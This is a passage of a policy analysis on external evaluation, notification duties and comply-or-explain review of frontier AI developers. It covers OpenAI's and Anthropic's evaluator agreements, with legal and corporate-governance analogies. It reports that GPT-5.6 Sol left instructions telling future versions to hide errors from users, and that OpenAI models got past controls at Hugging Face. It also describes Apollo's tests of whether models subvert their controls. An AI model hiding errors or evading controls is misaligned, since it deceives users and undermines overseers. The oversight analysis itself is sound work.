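Anthropic chose the consulting firm Accenture as its first embedded evaluator. Faculty, Accenture's specialist AI business, leads the work, and Anthropic pays for it. Accenture and Anthropic each expect to invest at least $1 billion in AI safety over five years, according to Tom's Guide. Anthropic is also discussing pilots with nonprofits that would use their own money. It acknowledges that there are no settled standards yet for evaluators' access, reporting and funding.

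The choice was awkward because Accenture also helps to sell Anthropic's products. The two companies announced a partnership in December 2025 and have run a joint business group since then, and Accenture promotes Anthropic's tools to other businesses. If Accenture's evaluators published a damaging report about Claude, they could hurt their own firm's sales as well as Anthropic's. NPR found no mention of the potential conflict in the companies' press releases, and Anthropic did not respond to NPR's request for comment.

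A group of evaluators argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators should have no other significant commercial business with the companies they assess. Anthropic's arrangement with Accenture doesn't meet that condition. Accenture is less financially dependent on Anthropic than a small evaluator would be, because it has many other clients and could more easily survive losing Anthropic, but it still has an interest in Claude's success.

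### OpenAI's four agreements

OpenAI took longer to choose its evaluators and picked specialists. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, from 16 November 2026, introduced the four organisations and the protocols on access, disputes, interviews with employees, conflicts of interest and publication. The table gives the main terms, drawn from Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) and the passages of OpenAI's announcement that thezvi quotes. Reinforcement learning, mentioned in METR's row, is training that rewards a model for successful behaviour.

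| Evaluator | What it examines | Access | Publication |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transluce (six weeks) | Whether OpenAI's own tests catch behaviour such as deception and manipulation | A handful of models, at least one of them internal-only; selected tests, past transcripts and safety documents | A report that leaves out results on internal-only models |
| Apollo Research (six people for four months) | Whether models try to undermine the controls on themselves or their successors | Selected models and checkpoints, training data, monitoring records and approved staff | Two reports with methods, conclusions and limitations |
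| METR (first phase) | Misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | Checkpoints, training and test records, and monitoring records from that run | Findings, after OpenAI redacts confidential information |
| Goodfire | Training runs, using tools that analyse a model's inner workings | Internal models and systems | Lessons and findings as the work proceeds |

Apollo's assignment is the most precisely defined. It will test four claims: that training did not reward models for subverting their controls, that demanding tests do not provoke them to try, that they have not tried during internal use, and that OpenAI could detect the reasoning behind such an attempt. According to UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety*, OpenAI has reported related behavior in GPT-5.6 Sol, which began leaving instructions during training that advised future versions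 to hide errors from users.

Testing stated claims gives the evaluator something definite to confirm or refute. A developer can't easily dismiss a report that one of its four claims is false. But a problem outside all four could go unexamined. Apollo's access covers only the agreed claims, specific models and set periods.

In October, METR proposed a broad survey of misalignment, including an analysis of incidents inside OpenAI. OpenAI acknowledged in a footnote that the scope they eventually agreed on was "less expansive." The two have provisionally agreed on a second, broader assessment of OpenAI's monitoring systems but have not settled what it will cover. The narrower scope of the first assessment is a clear 2026 case of a developer declining outside advice, although the advice was about how to conduct an evaluation, not whether to release a model.

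#### What the evaluators can see

All four organisations depend on OpenAI for further access. Transluce can ask for more as its work proceeds, and OpenAI decides whether to provide it. Transluce will publish what it requested, what OpenAI refused and how the refusals affected its conclusions. OpenAI may withhold material from Apollo because of technical difficulty, security risks or the need to protect intellectual property, but it has agreed not to withhold anything merely because it is unfavourable.

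That last promise is hard to verify. Suppose Apollo asks for the records of a training run and OpenAI refuses on security grounds. Apollo can report the refusal, but without seeing the records, it can't tell whether they contain something embarrassing. A neutral person who could inspect the disputed material would make the promise much stronger.

Tighter rules apply to conversations with staff. OpenAI selects the employees whom Apollo may interview, although Apollo can suggest names. Boise State Public Radio reports that if anyone else approaches Apollo's evaluators, the evaluators must inform OpenAI before having a substantive conversation. This would be a serious obstacle for an employee who wanted to raise a concern without alerting management.

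Apollo also faces limits on publishing what employees reveal. Suppose an approved engineer mentions that a monitoring system was off for a week. Apollo can publish this only if OpenAI formally attests to it or Apollo can establish it independently, perhaps from the system's records. If OpenAI declines to attest, Apollo may disclose the refusal and explain how it limits Apollo's conclusions, but the public would not learn what OpenAI had declined to confirm.

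#### What the evaluators can publish

OpenAI can read Transluce's report in advance and request redactions of intellectual property and other non-public information. Transluce otherwise has editorial control and may disclose whether redactions meaningfully affected its conclusions. Apollo has a similar right to explain the effect of redactions, and OpenAI may not request a redaction simply because a finding is unfavourable.

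The ban on publishing results about internal-only models may matter more. If Transluce found that OpenAI's tests had missed serious deception in such a model, it could warn OpenAI but not the public. Pressure from customers and regulators would be weakest while the model was still inside the company, when OpenAI could most easily change it. The published terms are unclear on whether Transluce could disclose the result if OpenAI later released the model.

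Transluce is taking no payment from OpenAI for the pilot, though OpenAI covers computing costs and provides equipment and office space. OpenAI must also approve each member of Transluce's team, and can screen them for security, confidentiality and conflicts of interest. thezvi thinks Goodfire's work looks much more like a contract to help OpenAI's researchers. He also cites a report by The Information that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire turned it down. The refusal suggests that Goodfire values its independence, but a former acquisition target is still an unusual choice of independent assessor.

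#### Whether they have a say in releases

Transluce's published terms give it no power to delay or prevent a release, and OpenAI mentions no such power in its descriptions of the other three agreements.

Transluce will, however, give its complete, unredacted findings to the board's Safety and Security Committee, which can delay releases. It can also take disputes over access or redactions to OpenAI's executives and the committee, or raise concerns with the committee directly if that fails. The committee can ignore the advice too, but its members would know what Transluce had found. Reporting to the committee may be the most valuable term in the agreement, because it prevents management from being the committee's only source of information about the assessment.

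### Whether OpenAI kept its promise

Shortly before the agreements, OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers closely involved with the outside investigation of the Hugging Face attack. According to thezvi, the stated reason was that they had inappropriately shared information during an outside safety collaboration. All three regard the new terms as a retreat from Altman's pledge.

One of them, Mikita Balesni, recalls that during his last week at OpenAI, outside auditors were negotiating with the company over small improvements to their access. He asked colleagues why this was necessary when Altman had already promised employee-like access, and nobody had a good answer. Another, Tomek Korbak, who had been OpenAI's technical contact for two of the outside investigators, wrote on X that the pledge had turned out to be "just an awkward overpromise". He thinks embedded auditing will achieve its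 aims only if auditors get the same level of access as employees and are not just hired to do a specific job.

OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet for embedded evaluations and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time. The company said assessors can ask to speak to more employees and can seek official statements about things they learn informally, Boise State Public Radio reports. Lama Ahmad, who leads this work at OpenAI, described the access as "deep" and said it covered some of the company's most sensitive tools and models.

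Transluce supports the dismissed researchers' main point, so it doesn't rest only on the word of people with an obvious grievance. Transluce has good reason to stay on good terms with OpenAI, yet it also states that its access is not comparable to "employee-level" or "employee-like" access. OpenAI's reply fairly defends the agreements as a first step but doesn't show that they deliver what Altman promised.

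OpenAI may have good reasons for some of the limits, since internal messages contain trade secrets and private conversations. But it already trusts thousands of employees with sensitive information under confidentiality agreements, and it could ask evaluators to sign the same ones. The dismissals make the limits on conversation more worrying, since employees may now be afraid to speak frankly even to evaluators whom OpenAI has approved.

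Full employee-like access would improve the evaluators' advice without changing its status. Most employees can't stop a release either.

### The White House Accord and levels of audit

On 29 September 2026, executives of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, SpaceXAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. They pledged to monitor what their systems can do and whether the systems follow human intentions, and to work with "an independent external auditor or evaluator" to assess their safety practices. NPR reports that these steps are voluntary and mentions no duty to act on the auditor's findings, so the auditor's role, as NPR describes it, is advisory.

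The wording also gives companies considerable room to decide what counts. An auditor might check whether a company follows its own safety rules, while an evaluator might test a single model. According to ITPro, OpenAI said in its November announcement that the four embedded assessments support its commitments under the Accord. thezvi finds this plausible but objects that none of the four will check whether OpenAI keeps to its own safety practices and commitments. A company could therefore satisfy a generous reading of the pledge without anyone examining how it makes decisions.

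A more exact standard could prevent this. One proposal grades audits by four AI Assurance Levels. AAL-1 involves an audit of particular systems over a limited time, while AAL-4 involves continuous verification that would hold up even if the developer tried to deceive the auditor. Transluce's six-week pilot, in which OpenAI decides on every request for further access, is much closer to AAL-1 than to AAL-4.

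However, the levels describe how much confidence an audit deserves, not what the developer must do about the findings. An AAL-4 auditor could establish beyond reasonable doubt that a model was dangerous and still have no power to stop its release. Stronger evidence would make the finding harder to dismiss, though, and regulators or directors with authority might act on it.

Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) warns that embedded evaluations "may not amount to much" if their findings have little influence on companies' decisions. Outsiders currently have few ways to find out how much influence the findings have. Transluce and OpenAI intend to run a second assessment, lasting about eight weeks, in early 2027, and OpenAI plans to share information on how evaluation results affect its model release decisions.

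## Notification, with or without a waiting period

Notification goes from the developer to an outsider, the reverse of advice. How much a duty to notify constrains the developer depends on who receives the notice, what triggers it, what it must contain and when it is due. A company that promises to inform the authorities of serious risks in good time still decides most of these terms itself.

### How a notice can have an effect

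The recipient of a notice may already have powers it can use once it knows the facts. A prosecutor who learns that a company is about to release a model with weak safeguards might open an investigation or ask a court for an order. Without the notification duty, the prosecutor might find out too late to use these powers. A developer that expects such action may improve its safeguards before it sends the notice.

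A recipient without such powers may still prepare for the harm. If a new model is very good at finding flaws in software, a hospital that gets a month's warning can repair its systems before attackers have the same tool. President Trump's executive order of 2 June 2026, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, relies mainly on this kind of preparation. It invites developers to give the government access to models with advanced cyber capabilities for up to 30 days before other trusted partners receive them. The government and the developer then choose those partners together, so that operators of critical infrastructure can strengthen their defences early. The order also sets up a clearinghouse to coordinate the search for software flaws and the distribution of patches.

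Preparation by others can reduce the developer's incentive to be careful. In the earlier invented example, a model had a 30% chance of doing harm of 1,000, and the developer bore a fifth of any harm. Suppose a month's warning lets everyone else halve the harm at no cost. If the developer releases the model without the fix, society's payoff rises from −200 to −50 and the developer's rises from 40 to 70. Making the fix would now give the developer only 37. The fix used to lower the developer's payoff by 6 and now lowers it by 33, so a penalty that was once large enough to secure the fix might no longer be enough.

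Having to notify a body that has no powers and no means to prepare barely constrains a developer. If a developer had to write to a university ethics committee before each release, and the committee had to keep the letters secret, its members might learn that a model helps people make pathogens, but they could not sue, stockpile vaccines or warn anyone. The developer might choose its words more carefully, and the letters could become evidence in a later lawsuit, but it would still lose nothing by going ahead with the release.

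A notice that arrives after a release can't affect that release, but it can help a regulator limit the damage or examine the next model more closely. Most incident reporting has this more modest purpose.

### The legal duties

The European Union, California and New York have passed laws that require frontier developers to notify public authorities. Developers can show that they comply with the EU's AI Act by signing and following the EU code of practice.

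| Rule | What triggers the notice | Who receives it | When it is due |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | A model's training passes 10²⁵ operations, or the developer learns that it will | European Commission | Within two weeks |
| EU code of practice | The developer puts a model with systemic risk on the market | The Commission's AI Office | By the time the model goes on the market |
| EU code of practice | A serious incident | AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities | Within 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm |
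| California's SB 53 | A critical safety incident | The state's Office of Emergency Services | Within 15 days of discovery |
| California's SB 53 | An incident that poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury | A suitable authority, such as the police | Within 24 hours of discovery |
| California's SB 53 | An assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use | Office of Emergency Services | Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule that the developer sets |
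| New York's RAISE Act, from 1 January 2027 | A safety incident | A new office in the Department of Financial Services | Within 72 hours of determining that it occurred |

The first duty in the table applies earliest in a model's life. Companies plan their computing power in advance, so they may have to notify the Commission before training has finished. A developer can argue in its notice that its model is an exception that poses no systemic risk, but the Commission can reject the argument. It can also designate a model that the developer failed to report. Developers therefore have little discretion over whether to notify, though the Commission mainly learns from the notice that a large model is coming.

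The evidence about danger comes later, in the report on each model's risks and safeguards that the code of practice requires. The AI Office may first see this report on the day of release. Incidents have tighter deadlines: two days for a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death, and fifteen for other serious harm to health, rights, property or the environment. The Commission can act on what it learns by restricting a model's availability or, since August 2026, by fining the developer.

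In California, the agency that receives reports has less power. Under the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), the Office of Emergency Services reviews incident reports and can pass them to the governor, the legislature, the federal government or other state agencies, but the act gives it no power to halt a model. The attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation from a developer with annual revenue above $500 million that fails to report or breaks its own safety framework. A developer complies if it promptly reports an alarming risk and has followed its framework.

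The office is better placed to prepare for harm, because its job is responding to emergencies. It receives the reports through its cyber defence centre's website, according to Cal OES's *California Cybersecurity Integration Center*. The summaries about internal use could be especially valuable, because the public can't observe a model that only the company's staff can use. But the developer carries out the assessment, writes the summary and can set the timetable. The act doesn't require the summary to arrive before internal use begins.

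Both kinds of report are exempt from California's public records law, and only staff with a specific need to know may see the reports on internal use. Starting in 2027, the office will publish an anonymised annual account of incidents. Secrecy keeps useful information from attackers and makes candour less risky for developers, but it also removes public pressure. According to an analysis by the California Assembly, amendments to an earlier, tougher draft of the bill removed a requirement to publish risk assessments for internally used models, limited some categories of incident to those that cause actual harm, and cut the maximum penalty from $10 million.

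### Would California have heard about Hugging Face?

The breach at Hugging Face shows how much notification can depend on the definition of an incident. SB 53 covers four kinds. The first two require death or bodily injury, one from unauthorized access to a model's weights and the other from loss of control of a model. The third is harm from a "catastrophic risk", which the act defines by reference to a single event that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or does over $1 billion of damage. The fourth is a model's use of deception to get around its developer's controls, if this happens outside a test designed to elicit such behaviour and shows that catastrophic risk has materially increased.

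Nobody appears to have been hurt at Hugging Face, so the breach would probably have to fit the last definition. OpenAI's models did get past its controls, but lawyers could dispute whether the models used deception and whether a test of hacking ability was designed to elicit an escape. The European code's category of serious cybersecurity breaches fits the incident more naturally.

A month after the breach, OpenAI asked California to extend its law to require monitoring of new models during training and evaluation for serious incidents, such as breaking into computer systems (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents*). This would close an important gap. California's reporting deadlines start when a developer discovers an incident, so a company that monitors its models carelessly may never discover one to report.

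OpenAI, which had lobbied against SB 53 the year before, has a commercial interest in its new position. Darren Kimura, whose company AI Squared specialises in AI control systems, told Quiroz-Gutierrez that the extra staff and technology could burden smaller competitors and give OpenAI a regulatory "moat". OpenAI had warned California's governor in 2025 that young companies often cannot absorb such costs. Kimura also thinks the protections may be necessary. A revenue threshold like the one in SB 53 would exempt most small developers.

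OpenAI has also proposed notifying the victims. In September, its chief global affairs officer argued in *The AI policy window is open. We need to act* (Lehane, 2026) that companies should have to send "prompt written notice" to any organisation whose security their models circumvent without permission during development or evaluation. The requirement would apply if the models materially access, alter or destroy protected systems or confidential information. Notifying victims is sensible because they can fix the vulnerability, change their passwords and warn their own customers. The requirement would have to define "prompt" as a number of days before anyone could enforce it.

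Legislators may struggle to define a reportable incident. Congress passed a law on reporting cyberattacks against critical infrastructure in 2022, and four years later the government still had no settled definition, according to Khan (2026) in *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*. A broad trigger could bury the recipient in trivial reports, while a narrow one could miss another case like Hugging Face. Khan also points out that incident reporting works badly for models with published weights, because the developer can't see what people do with their copies.

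### What developers promise voluntarily

Google DeepMind has wide discretion over whether to inform governments about a dangerous model. Under version 2.0 of its framework, from 2025, the company "aims to share information with appropriate government authorities" if a model reaches a critical capability level and poses an unmitigated material risk, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Serious Incident Reporting & Government Notifications* (2025). It may also tell other outside organisations. "Aims to" stops short of a commitment. More importantly, Google DeepMind itself judges whether a risk is unmitigated. If it considers its safeguards adequate, a model could reach a critical capability level without the company having any reason to tell a government.

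Anthropic once made a firmer promise to notify a US government entity if a model needed stronger protections than the ASL-2 Standard, the basic set of safeguards in its policy at the time. The company still decided whether a model needed them, but once it decided that one did, it had a clear duty to notify.

Version 3.4 of the Responsible Scaling Policy no longer contains that promise. The closest replacement concerns models that could replace the rare experts needed to develop new chemical or biological weapons. Once a model can do this, Anthropic plans to identify the most worrying routes to an attack, recommend ways to detect and respond to them early, and share this material with policymakers. That could help a government prepare, but officials would not necessarily learn which model had reached this capability, or when.

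Anthropic's old promise to notify officials would be less informative today than when the company made it. Anthropic now treats the next level of protection, ASL-3, as the minimum for models that could help people with basic scientific training make known chemical or biological weapons, so the promise might now require a notice for every new flagship model. The company also publishes an analysis when it releases a model significantly more capable than those it has already analysed. Officials get this analysis at the same time as the public.

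The June executive order provides for a waiting period of up to 30 days if developers agree to take part. The director of the National Security Agency determines which models it covers, after a classified process for measuring their cyber capabilities. The company therefore does not decide whether its model meets the threshold, although it must first choose to submit the model. The waiting period ends when the model goes to trusted partners, who may have it for some time before the public does.

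The draft order proposed a 90-day window rather than 30 days, according to *President Trump Signs Executive Order Seeking Government Review of AI Models*, a summary by the law firm Taft. Trump was due to sign a version on 21 May but rejected it hours beforehand, reportedly after his former AI adviser David Sacks raised concerns. In *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), the lobbying firm BGR acknowledges that some may dislike even the 30-day window but calls the voluntary framework "a workable starting point". The order expressly rules out using these provisions to create a mandatory licence or clearance for new models.

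### What merger review gains from a wait

A mandatory waiting period gives the recipient time to use its powers before the decision takes effect. American competition law has used one since the Hart-Scott-Rodino Act of 1976, which requires companies planning a large merger to notify the Federal Trade Commission and the Justice Department and then usually wait 30 days. If neither agency acts, the companies may complete the deal. Either agency can extend the wait by issuing a "second request" for documents and data, and the companies must then generally wait until 30 days after they have substantially complied.

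After this period, the agencies still can't forbid the merger themselves and have to persuade a court to stop it. The waiting period makes that lawsuit worthwhile because the agencies can sue before the merger is complete. In 1957 the Justice Department sued over El Paso Natural Gas's purchase of another pipeline company, but the companies completed the deal while the case was pending. In 1964 the Supreme Court ordered El Paso to give up the business, and the separation took another ten years. Congress had cases like this in mind when it passed the 1976 act.

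Even an agency that would usually lose in court can gain a lot from a waiting period. In the invented example without advance warning, the developer gets 40 by releasing the model as it is and 34 by fixing it first. Suppose a regulator would sue over the unfixed model, and losing the case would keep the developer from releasing it until it was worthless. If the regulator wins with probability q, the developer's expected return from refusing to make the fix is (1 − q) × 40, which is less than 34 once q is more than 15%. Merging companies make similar calculations when they offer to sell part of the business to avoid a lawsuit.

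In merger review, the companies may proceed if the agencies do nothing during the waiting period, but the agencies can still challenge the deal later. If the agencies make a second request for information, the companies only prolong the wait by answering slowly. Companies that complete a merger before the waiting period ends can be fined more than $50,000 a day.

A long enough waiting period works much like a veto. Some companies abandon a merger rather than go through a second request, and an AI model might lose its value faster than a merger does, because competitors keep releasing better models. A regulator that could extend the period indefinitely could block a release without ever refusing it. If the period is too short for the recipient to understand the model, its only effect is that the notice arrives slightly earlier.

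Competition agencies enforce a law against mergers that may substantially reduce competition, and courts have interpreted that law for decades. The United States has no comparable federal law against releasing a dangerous AI model, so a waiting period alone would give officials time to build a case but no law to base it on.

### OpenAI's proposal for a federal evaluation

On the day Trump signed his order, OpenAI proposed a compulsory form of review. Its *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), a blueprint for federal legislation, would require the most capable models to be evaluated by CAISI, the government's AI testing centre, before public release. CAISI would examine what a model can do, how well its safeguards work and how much risk remains. It could recommend changes but not approve or block the release. The developer would make the final decision and publish the findings and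 its response to them.

CAISI would have to finish its evaluation within a period set by law, whose length OpenAI leaves to Congress. If CAISI didn't finish in time because of "bandwidth, hardware, personnel, or other constraints", the developer could release the model without penalty. The evaluation would therefore work as a waiting period, followed by a duty to explain if CAISI finished in time. OpenAI wants to avoid a "single institutional gatekeeper" and to protect the practice of releasing models in small steps, so that developers can learn from each one.

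Fatima Faisal Khan, who analysed the blueprint for the Institute for Security and Technology, a think tank, thinks the deadline undermines the evaluation. CAISI's review would bind developers only to the extent that CAISI had the staff and tools to keep up with their releases, so developers would be most able to go ahead unchecked when it was busiest. In Khan's words, "a mandate whose failure mode is automatic permission inverts the usual precautionary logic". A draft House bill implies funding of roughly $100 million a year for CAISI. Khan expects its main difficulty to be the cost of hiring scarce experts, who can earn more in industry, and of building classified computing facilities.

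Suppose CAISI can evaluate two models at a time and needs the full 30 days for each. If five developers submit models on the same day, three of the models go on sale without an evaluation. A developer that wanted to avoid scrutiny could wait for a busy month to submit its model.

Khan suggests matching CAISI's funding to its workload, or replacing automatic permission with a time-limited extension. With one 30-day extension, CAISI could evaluate four of the five models. If silence counted as refusal, it would evaluate all five, but the last developer would have to wait three months through no fault of its own. An extension is a reasonable compromise, but the blueprint has no rule like the one for second requests, which pauses the waiting period while requested information is outstanding, and adding one would make the extension work better.

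OpenAI's plan partly protects against an overloaded evaluator. The requirement would begin only once CAISI had enough expertise and capacity, which should prevent the worst failures at the start, though there could later be too many releases for its staff to handle. OpenAI also wants federal agencies to stop using frontier systems that have not undergone a recognised safety evaluation. A developer that released its model after CAISI missed a deadline might therefore lose government customers, which would give it a reason to help CAISI finish the evaluation.

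Khan identifies a second weakness that more capacity would not fix. Even if CAISI finished on time and found a model dangerous, the developer could release it and face only bad publicity and possible lawsuits. She accepts that OpenAI has a legitimate reason for not putting one government censor between a company and the public, but damages paid after a biological attack do not undo it. Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential*, published the same month, instead supports government authority to block dangerous deployments.

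OpenAI's position had moved somewhat by September. The June blueprint limited incident reporting to deployed models, but Lehane also wanted notice of break-ins during development and called on governments to set shared standards for when development should slow or stop. He again recommended the blueprint but did not address Khan's criticism of the deadline or propose letting CAISI block a release.

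The blueprint could also weaken existing notification duties. OpenAI wants Congress to override state laws on the same frontier risks once a comprehensive federal framework is in place. But Congress can pass a law much faster than CAISI can hire experts and develop reliable tests, and Khan warns that state rules might disappear before their federal replacement works. California's emergency office could then stop receiving reports on internal use while CAISI was still unable to evaluate the models.

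## Comply-or-explain review

A comply-or-explain review differs from advice because the developer has a duty to respond publicly. OpenAI's blueprint, for example, would require developers to publish a response to CAISI's findings. The reviewer must make a recommendation specific enough for others to tell whether the developer followed it. The developer must then either follow it or explain its refusal to an audience that can judge the reasons.

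If a reviewer tells a developer to "strengthen monitoring", the developer can claim to have complied no matter what it does. Anyone who sees the records can check whether the developer followed a more specific recommendation, such as screening every internal use of a model before the model gets access to training code.

To outside readers, published advice can look much like comply-or-explain review. When Apollo Research advised against deploying an early version of Claude Opus 4, Anthropic published the warning in its system card and explained why it thought the later version was safer. Comply-or-explain review would have required that explanation, which Anthropic gave voluntarily. A duty to reply matters most when the developer's reasons are weak, because that is when it would rather not explain them.

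### The Cadbury Code

The method comes from British corporate governance. In 1991 the Financial Reporting Council, the London Stock Exchange and the accountancy profession set up a committee under Sir Adrian Cadbury, after several large companies had failed despite having recently published healthy-looking accounts. Its report, *The Financial Aspects of Corporate Governance* (1992), contained a short code of best practice. Among other things, the code recommended that boards include at least three non-executive directors and that no single person have unchecked power at the top of a company.

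The Code was not legally binding, but the Stock Exchange required each listed company to state in its annual report whether it complied and to give reasons for any departure. Shareholders could decide whether the reasons were good enough, and sell their shares or vote against the directors if not. The committee thought legislation would encourage boards to follow the letter of a minimum standard and ignore its spirit. It also wanted auditors to check the compliance statement wherever they could verify it objectively, so that a company could not simply assert that it had complied.

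There is some evidence that boards changed their behaviour as well as their paperwork after the Code. Dahya, McConnell and Travlos (2002), in *The Cadbury Committee, Corporate Performance, and Top Management Turnover*, compared how often British companies replaced their chief executives before and after it. Turnover rose and became more closely tied to poor performance, mainly in companies that had adopted its recommendations. But companies chose whether to adopt the recommendations, and those with demanding shareholders may have been more likely both to adopt them and to dismiss a failing chief executive.

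In *Corporate Governance in the UK*, Arcot, Bruno and Faure-Grimaud (2010) followed 245 non-financial companies from 1998 to 2004, under a later code that kept Cadbury's method. They recorded which provisions each company met and what it wrote about those it did not. Compliance increased over the period, but companies that departed from the code often gave standard explanations that revealed little about their circumstances.

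So the method seems to have been better at producing compliance than explanations. This may be because complying was easy. A large company can find another non-executive director without much trouble, and may prefer that to defending a departure every year.

Good explanations still seem to have been worth reading. In a companion study, *One Size Does Not Fit All, After All*, Arcot and Bruno found that companies with genuine reasons for departing from the code outperformed the others, and that compliance alone did not guarantee better results. An audience that punished every departure equally would push such companies into arrangements that suited them worse.

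Investors may not have read the explanations very closely. In *Comply or Explain*, MacNeil and Li (2006) examined large British companies that repeatedly departed from the code, and concluded that investors' tolerance depended on how well the shares were doing. An AI company's customers could easily behave the same way. If a new model is much better at writing software than its rivals, few buyers will study why the developer refused a reviewer's request for another month of tests.

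### Accident investigators

The US National Transportation Safety Board investigates plane crashes and other transport accidents but cannot regulate anyone. When it sends a safety recommendation to the Secretary of Transportation, federal law requires the Secretary to reply in writing within 90 days. The Secretary must state whether the department will adopt all, part or none of the recommendation, and give a timetable for any part accepted and detailed reasons for any part refused. The Board makes the exchange available to the public.

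The Board also grades the replies. It can classify a reply as unacceptable, for example because it is vague, and keep the recommendation open.

Recipients have acted acceptably on about four in five of the Board's recommendations over its history. It is hard to know how much the duty to reply contributed. The figure includes recommendations to recipients the 90-day rule doesn't cover, such as manufacturers and railways, and the Board could raise its success rate by making only recommendations it expected recipients to follow. Its reputation for careful investigation probably matters too.

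One failure of this kind of review began in 1988, when a fire in an airliner's cargo hold led the National Transportation Safety Board to recommend that the Department of Transportation's Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) require smoke detectors and fire-extinguishing systems in holds of that type, which were supposed to smother a fire by limiting its air. The FAA refused, largely because it thought the systems would cost too much for the protection they gave. In May 1996, a fire broke out in such a hold on ValuJet Flight 592, which was carrying chemical oxygen generators. The plane crashed in Florida, killing all 110 people on board. The FAA made the systems compulsory in 1998.

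The FAA had given a reason that experts could examine, but the reason was wrong, and the recommendation would have been expensive to follow. The recorded refusal did make responsibility easier to assign, and the Board listed the FAA's failure to require the systems among the probable causes of the crash. A developer that rejected a warning about a dangerous model would leave a similar record, which might worry its lawyers enough that it would change its decision.

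### Meta's Oversight Board

Meta's Oversight Board has heard cases since 2020. Its rulings on whether individual posts should stay on Facebook or Instagram bind Meta unless following them would break the law. Its recommendations about Meta's wider policies are not binding, but Meta must respond to them publicly, normally within 60 days.

A 2023 case from Cambodia involved both a binding ruling and a nonbinding recommendation. The Oversight Board ruled that Meta should remove a video in which Hun Sen, then the prime minister, threatened his political opponents with violence. It also recommended suspending his accounts for at least six months. Meta removed the video, as it had to, but refused to suspend the accounts, saying this would not be consistent with its policies.

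Meta has agreed to many other recommendations, and it committed to carrying out in full 15 of the 19 that the Board made after reviewing the 2021 suspension of Donald Trump's accounts. But a promise to comply also needs checking. The Board's tracking has a separate category for recommendations that Meta claims to have carried out, or to have been following already, without publishing evidence. An AI developer could give the same answer to a reviewer who recommended better monitoring, and only someone inside the company could tell whether it was true.

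These cases suggest that powerful organisations will make many changes that they are free to refuse. They are much weaker evidence that a developer would postpone a flagship model. A company that explains its board structure badly can do better the following year, but a developer can't take back a model's weights after releasing them. Shareholders can also see who sits on a board, whereas the evidence about an AI model is often secret and hard even for experts to interpret.

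### Anthropic's external reviews

Anthropic calls the external review of its Risk Reports an experiment. Reviewers receive a private version of a report, redacted only as needed to comply with the law or protect Anthropic's legal rights. They assess whether the report contains enough information and whether its reasoning is sound, explain where they disagree, and recommend ways to reduce the risks. Anthropic wants their judgments to "carry significant weight" with the public and its own staff.

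Anthropic expects to spend some time on reviewers' follow-up questions, but version 3.4 of its Responsible Scaling Policy doesn't require it to follow their recommendations or to explain publicly why it has rejected one. The review is therefore published advice, however thorough it is.

The policy doesn't require Anthropic to follow reviewers' recommendations or explain why it hasn't, which is strange because Anthropic accepts similar duties elsewhere in the policy. It must disclose every redaction in the public version of a Risk Report and aims to briefly justify each one, and the reviewers then assess those justifications. Once a report describes a safeguard, Anthropic must keep to that description or report any noteworthy departure. This is a form of comply or explain, applied to the company's own account of its practices rather than to an outsider's recommendations. Anthropic could extend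 it to reviewers' recommendations by adding a sentence or two to the policy.

#### When a review is compulsory

Anthropic must arrange a review if a Risk Report covers a model that has crossed the company's threshold for automated AI research and the public version is "significantly redacted". A report is significantly redacted if readers of the public version could not meaningfully assess whether they agree with Anthropic's conclusions. The chief executive, the Responsible Scaling Officer, the Board or the Trust can each decide that a report meets this definition. Anthropic itself decides whether a model has crossed the threshold.

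The Long-Term Benefit Trust can also request a review of all or part of any Risk Report. But that review may be private, in which case no outside audience would see the recommendations or any reply to them.

Before the Trust gained its power to request a review, Williams and Freund criticised the narrow conditions for compulsory review in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*. They thought Anthropic would effectively be "grading its own homework" in the meantime. Anthropic argues in its defence that no well-established organisations do this kind of work. Williams and Freund reply that Anthropic could encourage people to create such organisations by committing to work with them.

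In *Anthropic Risk Report*, thezvi writes that the Trust had not requested a review of the August 2026 Risk Report and thinks it should at least request one for the next report. METR reviewed parts of the report anyway, so the trustees may have seen little need to ask. But a request would have obliged Anthropic to provide the Trust with a review, so Anthropic could not have dropped it if relations with METR worsened.

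#### When the review arrives

Anthropic sends the report to reviewers within a week of submitting it to the Board and the Trust, and asks them to comment publicly within 30 days of receiving it. A review could appear five weeks after the directors received the report. By then, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer would have approved the report and decided what to do with the models.

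Anthropic says it will work towards finishing external reviews before the Board and the Trust consider a report, and may later require this. The order matters most for the few reports that the Board and the Trust have to approve, because otherwise they might vote without knowing what the reviewers thought.

### What METR's reviews changed

METR has reviewed Anthropic's risk assessments several times since 2025. The first review covered a pilot report on Claude Opus 4 and 4.1. In it, METR recommended changes to incident tracking, further tests and the filtering of training data. It also thought Opus 4 could in theory be doing a lot of "instinctual" misaligned reasoning that Anthropic's evaluations would not have revealed, though it considered this unlikely. Under a comply-or-explain rule, Anthropic would have had to state which of METR's recommendations it accepted.

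Anthropic has revised its reports during later reviews. METR (2026) reviewed the 11 February version of a report on sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6, then reviewed a new version it received on 3 March. In May, METR (2026) again published two reviews, this time of the section on automated research in the February Risk Report. One covered the existing text, and the other took account of changes METR expected Anthropic to make. These revisions suggest Anthropic takes METR seriously. METR described the differences between its reviews in appendices, so readers could learn from the reviewer what had changed.

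Even with the anticipated changes, METR (2026) thought that Anthropic's overall argument missed the possibility of AI greatly accelerating research before fully automating it. In July, Anthropic revised the part of its threshold that deals with acceleration, citing issues that had "come up in discussion". It didn't mention METR in the change log, so readers cannot tell whether it was responding to the objection. A public reply to each recommendation would have made that clear.

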